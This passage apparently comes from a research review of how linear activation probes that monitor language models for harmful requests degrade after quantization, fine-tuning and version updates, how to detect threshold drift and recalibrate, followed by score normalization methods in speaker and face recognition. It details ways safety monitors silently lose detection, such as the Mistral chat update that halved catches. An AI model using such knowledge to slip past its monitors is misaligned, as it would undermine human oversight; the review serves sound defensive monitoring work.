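Geometry explains much of this. If rotation were the only change, the old probe would keep a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 82% for a 35° rotation. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98%.

Simulated updates gave a much worse result. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained toxicity classifiers on the embeddings of two Qwen models (the activations at the last token, scaled to length 1), then added random noise to the embeddings to simulate an update. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 lowered the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator watching confidence would have noticed little.

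This noise seems to turn each embedding by about 31°, far more than the 1° or so that Sahoo and colleagues report. They added it to each of 896 dimensions, so its total length is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6. Real updates can be just as large without doing such damage. Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning turned the activations for individual prompts by 16° to 38° in Tsatsos's models. This is probably because a real update moves similar prompts in similar ways, whereas the simulated noise was independent for every text. Sahoo and colleagues also report a collapse when all embeddings move by the same vector, which is hard to explain, since a common shift should leave the order of the scores almost intact. They caution that real updates may behave differently from their simulation.

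### How often an update damages the ranking

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the largest test on real updates. Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. He then applied up to 12 updates to each model and tested the unchanged probes. With six layers and five training runs per probe, this gave 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and run.

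The updates fell into two broad kinds, quantization and fine-tuning. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model needs fewer resources to run. Fine-tuning trains the model further, in this case with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The operator can keep these matrices separate or merge them into the model. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantized model.

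| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in weights rather than from how the operator runs the model. Duan suggests that quantization does little harm because its designers try to preserve the model's behaviour, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

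How often the probes degraded also depended heavily on what they detect. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. The personal information probes may have degraded most often partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information, which could change the features those probes use. But other fine-tuning taught refusal, and the refusal probes were the most stable.

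A small drop in AUROC can accompany a large drop in detection at a strict threshold. For harmful requests, AUROC fell by a median of 0.024, while the share caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of ten percentage points.

The 2,520 cells come from only 21 updated models, so they provide less evidence than 2,520 independent results would. Duan's confidence intervals treat the cells as independent and are therefore too narrow. The cells also cover all six layers equally, including layers that an operator would have rejected. Still, the gap between 2% and over 40% is too wide for either problem to explain.

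In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested probes on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the models to refuse harmful requests lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by 4.8 to 9.8 points (on a scale of 0 to 100), and quantization lowered it by 0.2 to 3.6. They also tested a design, developed mainly to carry probes between model families, that replaces the activations with their angles to the activations from a fixed set of example prompts. After fine-tuning, these probes lost 3.3 to 4.2 points on the smaller model and 0.1 to 1.2 on the larger one.

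The information a probe needs usually survives the update. New probes that Duan trained on 42 of the updated cells recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) even found that new probes for truthfulness made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 (those trained further after the initial training on large amounts of text) than on its base model. One explanation, from *Feature Drift* by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, is that fine-tuning keeps most of a model's features but changes when and how strongly they are active.

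Because retesting every probe takes work, Duan also tried to predict which ones would fail. His predictor used only what an operator knows before testing the updated model, such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. For a type of update missing from its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. For a model missing from its training data, it was barely better than such averages (0.67 and 0.64), which is unsurprising given that only two models were available for training. The predictor could help an operator choose which probes to retest first, but it can't replace retesting.

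### A threshold that fails while the ranking holds

Shire and Kim measured how many false alarms the old threshold causes after an update, which Duan did not. They tested 16 updates between public versions of open models, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 update-dataset pairs. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, chose the layer where the probe best ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones on the old model, and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they ran the same prompts through the new model without changing the probe, layer or threshold.

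A 1% threshold set on 1,000 prompts is noisy because it depends on about ten of them. To reduce the noise, Shire and Kim randomly split the harmless prompts 1,000 times into one part for setting the threshold and another for testing it, and averaged the results. They counted a cell as damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cells in the first group, which mostly compared a base model with its chat version. In the second group, which compared chat models or successive stages of post-training, the rate at least doubled in two cells and fell sharply in one. The table shows eight of the 18 cells. SFT (supervised fine-tuning on example answers) is usually the first stage of post-training, and DPO (training on preferences between answers) often follows it.

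| Update | New FPR divided by old | TPR before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 0.413 → 0.681 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 0.420 → 0.570 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 0.371 → 0.427 | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 0.710 → 0.898 | 0.973 → 0.976 |
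| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 0.829 → 0.837 | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both chat | 2.3 | 0.773 → 0.839 | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the Mistral base model with its chat version, although the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. (The ratio in the table is slightly higher than these figures imply because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from each division.) If the scores were normally distributed with a constant spread, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would cause this rise. Detection doubled, from 39.6% to 79.1%, because harmful prompts also scored higher.

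The opposite happened between two chat versions of Mistral-7B. At the same threshold, the share of harmless prompts flagged fell from about 1% to about 0.05%, and detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. This kind of failure is more dangerous than a flood of false alarms, which people soon notice, because a drop in alarms may look like good news. It happened in only one of the 18 cells, too few to estimate how common it is.

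A looser target makes the ratios smaller. With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, the rate at least doubled in five cells instead of ten. This would be expected with a normal distribution, where a shift of 0.3 standard deviations raises a 1% rate to 2.1% but a 5% rate only to 8.9%. The looser target does not prevent the shift, and it adds more false alarms in absolute terms.

An average false-positive rate can also hide a change for particular prompts. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the rate on ordinary harmless prompts rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged more than twice as many of XSTest's safe prompts, which are harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. A probe at one middle layer of Mistral flagged 5.3% of these prompts in the base model and 48.0% in the chat version.

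Tsatsos's conclusion that probes carry over to successor models therefore needs a qualification, because he judged them by AUROC, which measures how well they rank prompts. Shire and Kim point out that after the training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, his probes flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful at the probes' default threshold. Duan's reassuring results for quantization need the same qualification, since they also concern ranking. Shire and Kim did not test quantization, but they describe an anonymous study of another form of compression, which removes half of a model's weights. After this compression, a probe flagged a smaller share of prompts at a fixed threshold, and a well-preserved AUROC did not guarantee that the model still refused harmful requests.

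### Why the ranking survived in one study and not in the other

Fine-tuning damaged the ranking in over 40% of Duan's cells but, by the same criteria, in none of Shire and Kim's 18. Shire and Kim could not explain the difference. One likely reason is that they report their main results at the layer where the probe worked best, while Duan's figures cover all six layers. Shire and Kim also saw larger losses at other layers, up to 0.11.

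Which tokens a probe reads may matter too. Duan's probes read the last token before the model's answer, while Shire and Kim averaged over the prompt's tokens. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared these positions in six model families, using probes that detect who wrote a text. Probes that read the text itself lost little accuracy between the base model and the final version. Post-training had reorganized the information at the position where the model forms its answer, and in four of the six families it had also made that information harder to read.

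Shire and Kim's results also changed when they used the last token instead of averaging. With the last token, AUROC fell by 0.048 when OLMo-2 went from base to SFT, almost enough to count as damage under Duan's criteria. In two updates of chat models, the false-positive rate fell by half or more, although with averaging it had doubled in one and stayed nearly constant in the other. Shire and Kim chose the layers again for this comparison, so the token position may not be the only cause. But the same update can make one probe too strict and another too lenient.

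### The first stage of post-training

The step from a base model to its first post-trained version seems to cause most of the increase in a monitor's false positives. In OLMo-2, the false-positive rate rose almost sixfold at this step and by 5% to 6% at each of the next two. In Tulu 3, a post-trained version of Llama-3.1, two later stages lowered the rate by 22% and 10%.

Other work on the OLMo models also found that probes change most between the base model and its post-trained versions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared the directions of probes trained on successive versions of OLMo. The directions for three post-trained versions were within about 4° of each other, but the base model's was 44° away in the 7-billion-parameter model and 34° away in the 32-billion-parameter one. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the accuracy of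 probes on OLMo-2 rose from 0.787 on the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off. Shire and Kim also describe two anonymous papers from October 2026. *Fighting the drift* found that most of the loss in probes' performance occurs during supervised fine-tuning, and *The base case* found that updating a model that has already had post-training moves the threshold less than updating a base model.

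This is good news for operators, who mostly deploy post-trained models and should train their probes on those. But a new release can differ from the previous one by much more than one training stage, as the collapse between the two Mistral chat versions shows. Part of the sixfold rise at the first stage may also come from the text format, because Shire and Kim's test of OLMo-2 gave the base model plain text and the SFT version the same text in chat format.

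Similar problems affect Shire and Kim's comparison of their two groups of cells. The groups differ in the kind of update, the format of the prompts, the mix of datasets and the number of prompts used to set the threshold. Shire and Kim chose the second group, but not the first, by a rule fixed in advance. It is unclear which of these differences explains why eight of nine cells failed in one group and three of nine in the other. Some updates also changed the model's configuration, such as how it encodes token positions. All the models were open and had at most 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that most people use.

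### A shift and a change of spread

Most of the change in the false-positive rate comes from two simple quantities, the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores. Let these be μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. Shire and Kim's two-moment model takes each old score f and predicts a new one:

predicted new score = μ₁ + (f − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

The statistical model keeps the shape of the old score distribution but changes its centre and spread. The share of predicted scores that reach the old threshold is the predicted false-positive rate. For models A and B, the formula reduces to 0.5 + 1.2f and is exactly right.

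The model's estimates of the change in the false-positive rate were usually close on real updates. Shire and Kim registered their predictions for 63 cells (nine updates at seven layers each) before they had seen any test scores from the second group of updates. The estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90.5% of the cells, compared with 73.0% for a version that shifted the scores but kept their spread.

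Many of those cells hardly changed, which makes them easy to predict. Among the 22 where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model was close in 77% and a shift alone was close in 41%. The gap was larger in the first group of updates, at 86% and 27% of 120 cells. Correcting only for a shift would therefore often fail. The two-moment model needs the mean and standard deviation of the new scores, so it can explain a change but can't forecast one before someone has run the updated model.

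### Finding the damage without new labels

An operator who has kept the harmless prompts that set the threshold can run them through the new model and look at their scores. Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check treats these scores as normally distributed and calculates how much the false-positive rate has changed at the threshold T:

G = P(Z ≥ (T − μ₁) / σ₁) / P(Z ≥ (T − μ₀) / σ₀)

Here Z is a standard normal variable. The check warns the operator if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For a switch from model A to model B with T at 2.326, G is 6.4% / 1% = 6.4, so the check would raise a warning.

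Shire and Kim tested the check on the first group of updates, using every second layer of each model. This produced 156 cells, about two thirds of them damaged. They compared the check with a rule based on Duan's criteria, which gives a warning if the AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05 or is below 0.70, and with two other checks that need no new labels.

| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
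|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule missed nearly all of the damaged cells. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks for any difference between the old and new scores, wrongly flagged nearly half of the undamaged cells because many changes in the scores have little effect at the threshold.

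Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the estimated-rate check and is easier to explain. Neither check is exact. If only one update in ten did real damage, about half of the estimated-rate check's warnings would be false. That is acceptable because a false warning requires little more from the operator than a second measurement on other harmless prompts.

### Moving the threshold or correcting the scores

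The simplest repair is to run the stored harmless prompts through the new model and choose a new threshold that 1% of them reach. In the first group of updates, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Fresh harmless prompts from the same source worked equally well (0.96 to 1.02). The repair requires 1,000 prompts and no new labels, and it leaves the probe unchanged.

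The new threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily detection. In the Mistral update with the largest rise, detection was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% with the new threshold. In the other cells of the first group, it stayed close to its old level or rose. The prompts used to set the new threshold must also resemble those used to set the original. According to Shire and Kim, *The base case* found that harmless inputs from a different population left the false-positive rate off target. Operators also need to protect the stored prompts from tampering, because anyone who can change them can change the threshold.

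Quantile transfer works without a set of known harmless prompts. If 2% of ordinary traffic scored above the threshold before the update, the operator chooses a new threshold that 2% of traffic exceeds afterwards. When 1% of traffic was harmful both before and after the update, the false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.09 times its target. But the method weakens the monitor when misuse increases. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, harmful prompts made up most of the traffic above the threshold and pushed it higher. On the seven updates that Shire and Kim tested with the Aegis 2.0 dataset, the false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and the probe caught only about 21% to 23% of harmful prompts.

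Restandardisation keeps the threshold and replaces the stored means and standard deviations, m and s in the probe's formula, with values from the new model. When these were computed on the probe's original training prompts, half of them harmful, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. When they were computed on traffic that was 99% harmless, the rate was about 5 to 24 times its target, which was worse than no repair in eight of nine cells. This happens because a typical harmless prompt lies well below the mean along the probe's direction when half of the prompts are harmful, but close to the mean when nearly all are harmless. Restandardising on mostly harmless traffic therefore raises that prompt's score even if the update changed nothing.

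### Why realignment succeeded in one study and failed in the other

Realignment is meant to undo the update's effect on the activations. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map A that turns the new activations h′(x) into something close to the old ones. The unchanged probe then scores A h′(x).

Duan tested this on 216 cells. The probe needed no repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired the other 111. His standard was fairly lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70, but the results were much better than that. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. When he deliberately mismatched the old and new activations, the map made the probes worse, so the success was not an artefact of the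 fitting.

Shire and Kim seem to find the opposite. They fitted two kinds of map, a general linear one (ridge regression) and one that can only rotate or reflect the activations (orthogonal Procrustes), and kept the old threshold. With the general map, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 18 main cells and in all nine of their own fine-tuned models. With the orthogonal map, it did so in 10 of the 18 cells and in three of the nine fine-tuned models.

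Duan measures whether harmful prompts again score above harmless ones, while Shire and Kim measure whether 1% of harmless prompts again reach the old threshold. A map can restore the ranking without restoring the 1% rate, because even a small error in the mean or spread of the scores changes how many prompts reach a strict threshold. Realignment also preserved the AUROC in Shire and Kim's cells, but the AUROC had not dropped there, so they could not test the repair that Duan had shown to work.

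After the rotation, the two-moment model again accounted for the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in every case. Only a shift and a change in spread remained, and choosing a new threshold on harmless prompts corrects for both. If a probe no longer ranks prompts correctly, an operator can therefore realign it and then set a new threshold. Where the ranking is intact, as in all 18 of Shire and Kim's main cells, a new threshold is enough.

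Realignment may not always restore the ranking as fully as it did for Duan. According to Shire and Kim, *Fighting the drift* applied realignment across the post-training stages of OLMo-3 and Qwen3-4B. Realignment closed much of the gap between the original probe and a newly trained one, but the realigned probe sometimes still did worse than the new probe, and in some cases it did worse than the original.

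## Score normalization in speaker recognition and other biometrics

Choosing a new threshold on stored harmless prompts, which worked well after model updates, closely resembles a method in speaker recognition called score normalization. Since the late 1980s, engineers in that field have tried to make one threshold work for thousands of people. They usually keep the threshold fixed and rescale the scores so that impostors' scores have the same mean and spread for everyone. Researchers have since applied score normalization to faces and signatures too.

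### Why one threshold failed

A speaker verification system uses a person's voice to check that they are who they claim to be, for instance when a customer phones a bank. *A Tutorial on Text-Independent Speaker Verification* (Bimbot, Bonastre and colleagues, 2004) describes how it works. When a speaker enrols, the system turns recordings of their voice into a statistical model, or voiceprint. Later it scores a new recording, the test recording, against the voiceprint of the person the caller claims to be, and accepts the caller if the score is above a threshold. An impostor is anyone who claims to be someone else. Accepting an impostor is a false positive, and rejecting a genuine speaker is a miss.

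The score s(e, t) for enrolled speaker e and test recording t is usually the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

s(e, t) = log [ p(t | speaker e) / p(t | another speaker) ]

If the system could compute both probabilities exactly, a score would mean the same thing for every speaker and every recording, but it has to estimate them from limited data. Bimbot and colleagues explain that voiceprints differ in quality because people enrol with different amounts of speech, different words and different background noise. The test recording may also come from another phone, or from a speaker who has aged or fallen ill. These differences can raise or lower all the scores of one speaker or one recording.

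Some people are also harder to recognize than others. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998) sorted speakers into four types in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*. Sheep are ordinary speakers, whom the system recognizes well. Goats are hard to recognize and cause many of the misses. Impostors tend to score high against the voiceprints of lambs, and wolves score high against other people's voiceprints. The impostors in the study were simply other speakers, so this can happen without any imitation.

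Doddington and colleagues looked for these types in a 1998 evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They used only women's voices and one type of telephone microphone, to exclude other causes of variation. Their tests confirmed that speakers differ in all three ways, though probably along a continuum rather than in distinct classes. The quarter of speakers who were most like goats caused 75% of the misses. That figure is uncertain because it is based on only about five misses (1% of 535 trials with genuine speakers). The evidence for lambs and wolves is much stronger and comes from 399,462 impostor trials.

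Face recognition has the same problem. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found that false-positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates differed much less. The test used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from US government databases. NIST's ongoing comparison, *FRTE Demographics*, sets a single threshold for each algorithm so that 0.003% of comparisons between different people produce a false match overall, then compares the rates by sex, age and region of birth. NIST attributes false matches mainly to similar anatomy. They occur even in pristine photographs, so better cameras would not remove them.

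Such a strict threshold makes the differences look larger. If scores are normally distributed, the shift of 1.3 standard deviations behind Shire and Kim's worst update would raise a rate from 0.003% to 0.33%, more than a hundredfold increase.

### A threshold for each speaker

The most direct solution is to give every speaker their own threshold. Mirghafori and Heck (2002), in *An Adaptive Speaker Verification System*, did this at Nuance, a speech technology company. They ran a fixed batch of impostor recordings against each voiceprint and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. The threshold for that speaker was then

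threshold = μ + k × σ

where k depends on how many false positives the customer will accept. For a normal distribution, k is 1.64 for a rate of 5%. Real impostor scores are not quite normal, and with values of k from the normal distribution, a target of 1% produced an actual rate of 1.18%. Taking k from real impostor scores in another dataset brought it to 0.94%.

Mirghafori and Heck mainly wanted to solve a problem with updating voiceprints. Their system added recordings it had accepted to the speaker's voiceprint. This made the system more accurate, but it also raised impostors' scores, so more impostors passed the old threshold. The system could then add an impostor's speech to the voiceprint, which made the next mistake more likely.

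They tested this with about 5,000 Japanese voiceprints. For each speaker, the system received eight more recordings, one of them by an impostor, and could update the voiceprint after each one.

| | False positives before and after updates | Misses before and after updates |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 1.10% → 4.23% | 25.43% → 1.39% |
| Speaker-specific thresholds, recomputed after each update | 1.10% → 1.26% | 33.70% → 6.96% |

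With the shared threshold, the false-positive rate almost quadrupled even though the system had become much better at telling speakers apart. Recomputing the thresholds nearly stopped the rise and, in the last round, cut the rate at which impostors corrupted voiceprints from 10.14% to 5.96%. But the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where the false-positive and miss rates are equal) ended higher, at 3.07% instead of 2.30%.

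Over the updates, the average score of the stored impostor recordings fell faster than that of the actual impostors. Mirghafori and Heck attributed this to the recordings containing different strings of digits. They therefore computed each new mean as 90% of the value at enrolment plus 10% of the latest value. Mismatched text also affected the first thresholds they set. A target of 6% gave an actual rate of 6.01% on an English dataset where the impostor batch matched the test closely, but 9.08% on a Japanese dataset with a poorer match.

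As few as 30 impostor recordings improved the results, and there was little further gain beyond about 180. With only 30, it worked better to estimate a separate mean for each voiceprint but use one average standard deviation for all of them, because estimating each standard deviation from so few recordings adds error. If scores are normally distributed and both the mean and standard deviation are estimated from 30 cases, an error of one standard error in either direction moves a 1% false-positive rate to 0.4% or 2.4%. If the standard deviation is already known, the rate moves to 0.6% or 1.6%.

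### Z-norm and T-norm

Zero normalization, or Z-norm, uses the same two numbers but changes the score instead of the threshold. The engineer scores a cohort of impostor recordings against the voiceprint e, takes their mean μₑ and standard deviation σₑ, and computes

z(e, t) = [s(e, t) − μₑ] / σₑ

Comparing z with a shared threshold k gives the same decisions as comparing the raw score with μₑ + kσₑ, so Z-norm is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each speaker. Normalized scores are more convenient when many people or programs use them, because a given score corresponds to roughly the same false-positive rate for every speaker.

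The method works the same way on models A and B. A raw score of 2.9 from A stays at 2.9, above the threshold of 2.326. The same raw score from B, whose harmless cases have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, becomes (2.9 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 2.0 and falls below the threshold.

Bimbot and colleagues give two reasons for normalizing impostors' scores rather than those of genuine speakers. Recordings of other people are easy to find, but a real system rarely has many test recordings of each customer. Impostor scores also account for most of the variation that makes the threshold unreliable.

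Z-norm corrects for differences between voiceprints, including those that make some speakers lambs. It cannot correct for a noisy phone line, because the cohort recordings came over other lines. Test normalization, or T-norm, fills that gap. It compares the test recording t with a cohort of other people's voiceprints and uses the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ of those scores:

T-norm score = [s(e, t) − μₜ] / σₜ

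Suppose a caller on a bad line scores only 1.2 against their own voiceprint. If the same recording has an average score of −0.8 against other voiceprints, with a standard deviation of 0.8, its normalized score is (1.2 + 0.8) / 0.8 = 2.5, and the system accepts the caller. T-norm also lowers the scores of wolves, speakers who score high against everybody's voiceprints. Its drawback is that the system has to make these comparisons during each call, whereas it can compute the numbers for Z-norm in advance.

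Neither method fully solves the problem of goats. If a person's genuine recordings score low while impostors' scores are normal, the impostor scores contain nothing to correct.

Some variants use separate cohorts for different conditions. H-norm, for example, stores a mean and standard deviation for each type of telephone handset and uses the pair for the handset used in the call. Mobile phones made it hard to tell which handset a caller had, so Douglas Reynolds, an MIT researcher, developed C-norm, which groups the cohort recordings automatically and treats each group as a handset type.

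### Correcting for the speaker and the recording together

ZT-norm applies the two corrections one after the other. It first applies Z-norm to the score in question and to the scores of the test recording against the cohort voiceprints e₁, e₂ and so on. It then applies T-norm to the results:

ZT-norm score = [z(e, t) − mean of z(eⱼ, t)] / standard deviation of z(eⱼ, t)

The mean and standard deviation are computed over the cohort voiceprints eⱼ. The cohort recordings must also be scored against the cohort voiceprints, because each z(eⱼ, t) is calculated with its own mean and standard deviation.

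Symmetric normalization, or S-norm, simply averages the other two:

S-norm score = ½ × { [s(e, t) − μₑ] / σₑ + [s(e, t) − μₜ] / σₜ }

It suits systems that treat the enrolment and test recordings alike, because swapping the two leaves the result unchanged.

Adaptive S-norm uses the same formula, but it computes each mean and standard deviation from only the highest-scoring members of the cohort, often the top 200. These tend to be the recordings most similar to the one being scored, so a Cantonese speaker gets a mostly Cantonese cohort without anyone labeling the languages. The average score of the top 200 is well above that of the whole cohort, so most impostors get negative scores. A threshold of 2.326 therefore no longer corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1%, and the engineer has to choose a new threshold using other impostor recordings.

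### Why rescaling can improve accuracy

Normalization adjusts scores by different amounts for different speakers or recordings, so it can change their order when the scores are pooled, which a uniform shift or rescaling would not do.

In the two-model example, suppose an operator pools equal numbers of cases from A and B and sets one raw threshold so that 1% of all harmless cases raise an alarm. That threshold is 3.0, and it catches 31% of harmful cases from A and 66% from B, or about 49% overall. With normalized scores, the monitor catches 57% of harmful cases from each model at the same false-positive rate. At a 10% false-positive rate, normalization raises the overall detection rate by less, from 86% to 89%.

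Auckenthaler, Carey and Lloyd-Thomas introduced T-norm in 2000 and noticed that it reduced misses mainly at low false-positive rates. Navrátil and Ramaswamy (2003) tried to explain why in *The Awe and Mystery of T-Norm*. If each recording's impostor scores are normally distributed but have their own mean and spread, the pooled scores are not normal. T-norm gives every recording's impostor scores the same mean and spread, so the pooled distribution becomes normal. On data from NIST's 2002 evaluation, T-norm brought the impostor scores closer to a normal distribution in all four systems they tested.

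Newer speaker recognition systems based on neural networks still benefit from score normalization. In *Pushing the Frontiers of Self-Distillation Prototypes Network*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a system without labels for who was speaking. Adaptive S-norm lowered its equal error rate from 1.63% to 1.29% on one standard test and from 3.38% to 2.80% on a harder one. Z-norm and T-norm alone each reached 1.37% on the first test, so most of the gain there came from normalizing at all rather than from the choice of method.

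### The choice of cohort

The cohort often matters more than the formula. In *Analysis of Score Normalization in Multilingual Speaker Recognition*, Matějka, Novotný and colleagues (2017) tried each normalization method with three cohorts on NIST's 2016 evaluation, which used Cantonese and Tagalog telephone calls. Their system had learned mostly from other languages and phone networks. The first cohort came from older NIST data and matched the test poorly. The second contained unlabelled recordings from the new phone networks, nearly all in the test languages, and the third combined the two.

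The table shows the detection cost, a weighted sum of misses and false positives at the best shared threshold. Lower is better, and a system that rejected everybody would have a cost of 1.

| Normalization | Mismatched cohort | Matched cohort | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| Z-norm | 0.881 | 0.793 | 0.866 |
| T-norm | 0.900 | 0.751 | 0.837 |
| ZT-norm | 0.981 | 0.803 | 0.827 |
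| S-norm | 0.879 | 0.748 | 0.829 |
| Adaptive S-norm, top 200 | 0.892 | 0.680 | 0.677 |

Without normalization, the system was barely better than one that rejects every caller. A cohort of mismatched recordings helped only a little, and with ZT-norm it made results worse. Matched recordings helped every method. Adding mismatched recordings to them hurt all the ordinary methods but not adaptive S-norm, which could pick out the useful recordings. Across all tests, the recordings it selected matched the speakers' language 68% of the time and their gender 92% of the time.

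Matching the phone network was not enough, since a cohort with similar recording channels but other languages gave a cost of 0.742 with adaptive S-norm. A large collection in 57 languages gave 0.771. Matějka and colleagues recommend a broad pool of languages and channels that includes some data from the target setting. They also found that normalizing with a very different cohort could give worse results than not normalizing at all, as happened when they used the 2016 recordings to normalize English calls from 2010.

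*Using the Enrollment Gallery as Evidence* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports both a gain and a loss with the same cohort. Their system labels who is speaking in a long recording, such as a meeting, and rejects people who have not enrolled. They compared an outside cohort of 2,170 short recordings with a cohort made from the other enrolled speakers. For each, they measured the share of enrolled speakers' segments that the system labelled correctly when it accepted 1% of segments from unenrolled people.

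| | Korean meetings | Synthetic benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| No normalization | 81.6% | 87.9% |
| Z-norm, outside cohort | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| T-norm, outside cohort | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Z-norm, other enrolled speakers | 41.7% | 82.2% |
| T-norm, other enrolled speakers | 47.8% | 80.7% |

The outside cohort added almost four percentage points on the meetings and took away more than six on the benchmark. Heo and colleagues suggest that normalization added noise to benchmark scores that were already comparable, because the benchmark consists of audiobook recordings with nearly uniform sound and the outside cohort sounded quite different.

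Using the other enrolled speakers as the cohort cut accuracy roughly in half on the meetings, even though their recordings came from the same rooms and microphones as the test material. Many people had enrolled from the same meeting, so their recordings shared a background sound and scored high against each other, which gave these speakers a high mean μₑ. Their later recordings came from other meetings and didn't get these higher scores, but Z-norm still subtracted the high mean, so the system rejected many of their genuine segments. Speakers who had enrolled separately had a low mean and received many false positives.

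Heo and colleagues also looked at the pattern of a segment's scores across all enrolled speakers and lowered the segment's score if the pattern didn't fit the claimed speaker. This raised accuracy to 85.3% on the meetings and 91.1% on the benchmark, without an outside cohort. Combining this method with T-norm using the outside cohort gave 87.7% on the meetings.

*Impostor-centric T-Norm in speaker verification* (Pearson, 2008) found that T-norm's results varied considerably with the make-up of the cohort, but that a cohort of 15 well-chosen voiceprints could be enough.

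### What normalization leaves unequal

Equal false-positive rates do not imply equal detection rates. Poh and Bengio (2004) point out in *An Investigation of F-ratio Client-Dependent Normalisation on Biometric Authentication Tasks* that Z-norm aligns impostors' scores but can leave genuine scores in different places for different people. Models A and D already have matching harmless scores, so Z-norm would change nothing, and a threshold of 2.326 would still catch 57% of harmful cases from A but only 9% from D.

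Mariéthoz and Bengio (2005), in *A Unified Framework for Score Normalization Techniques*, derived Z-norm and T-norm from probability theory to identify their assumptions. The derivation works if genuine and impostor scores are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Real scores may not meet these conditions, and Mariéthoz and Bengio suggest that more flexible distributions might do better.

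Poh and Bengio proposed F-norm, which also uses the genuine scores. It subtracts the impostor mean, as Z-norm does, but divides by the distance between the genuine mean and the impostor mean. Up to a constant factor, the formula is

F-norm score = [s(e, t) − μₑ] / [β(gₑ − μₑ) + (1 − β)(g − μ)]

Here gₑ is the mean of speaker e's genuine scores, and g and μ are the genuine and impostor means over all speakers. The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets how much to rely on the speaker's own data. The weighting matters because the researchers had only two or three genuine recordings per person from which to estimate gₑ. In 13 experiments with faces and voices, F-norm had a lower average error than Z-norm, although the difference was not significant in every experiment. Subtracting a separately estimated threshold for each person, without this weighting, was worse than not normalizing at all.

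F-norm does not keep false-positive rates equal across models. If it used full information (β = 1) on models A and D, both models would have a mean score of 0 for harmless cases and 1 for harmful ones. A shared threshold of 0.93 would then catch 57% of harmful cases from A and 53% from D, but it would flag 1% of A's harmless cases and 18% of D's.

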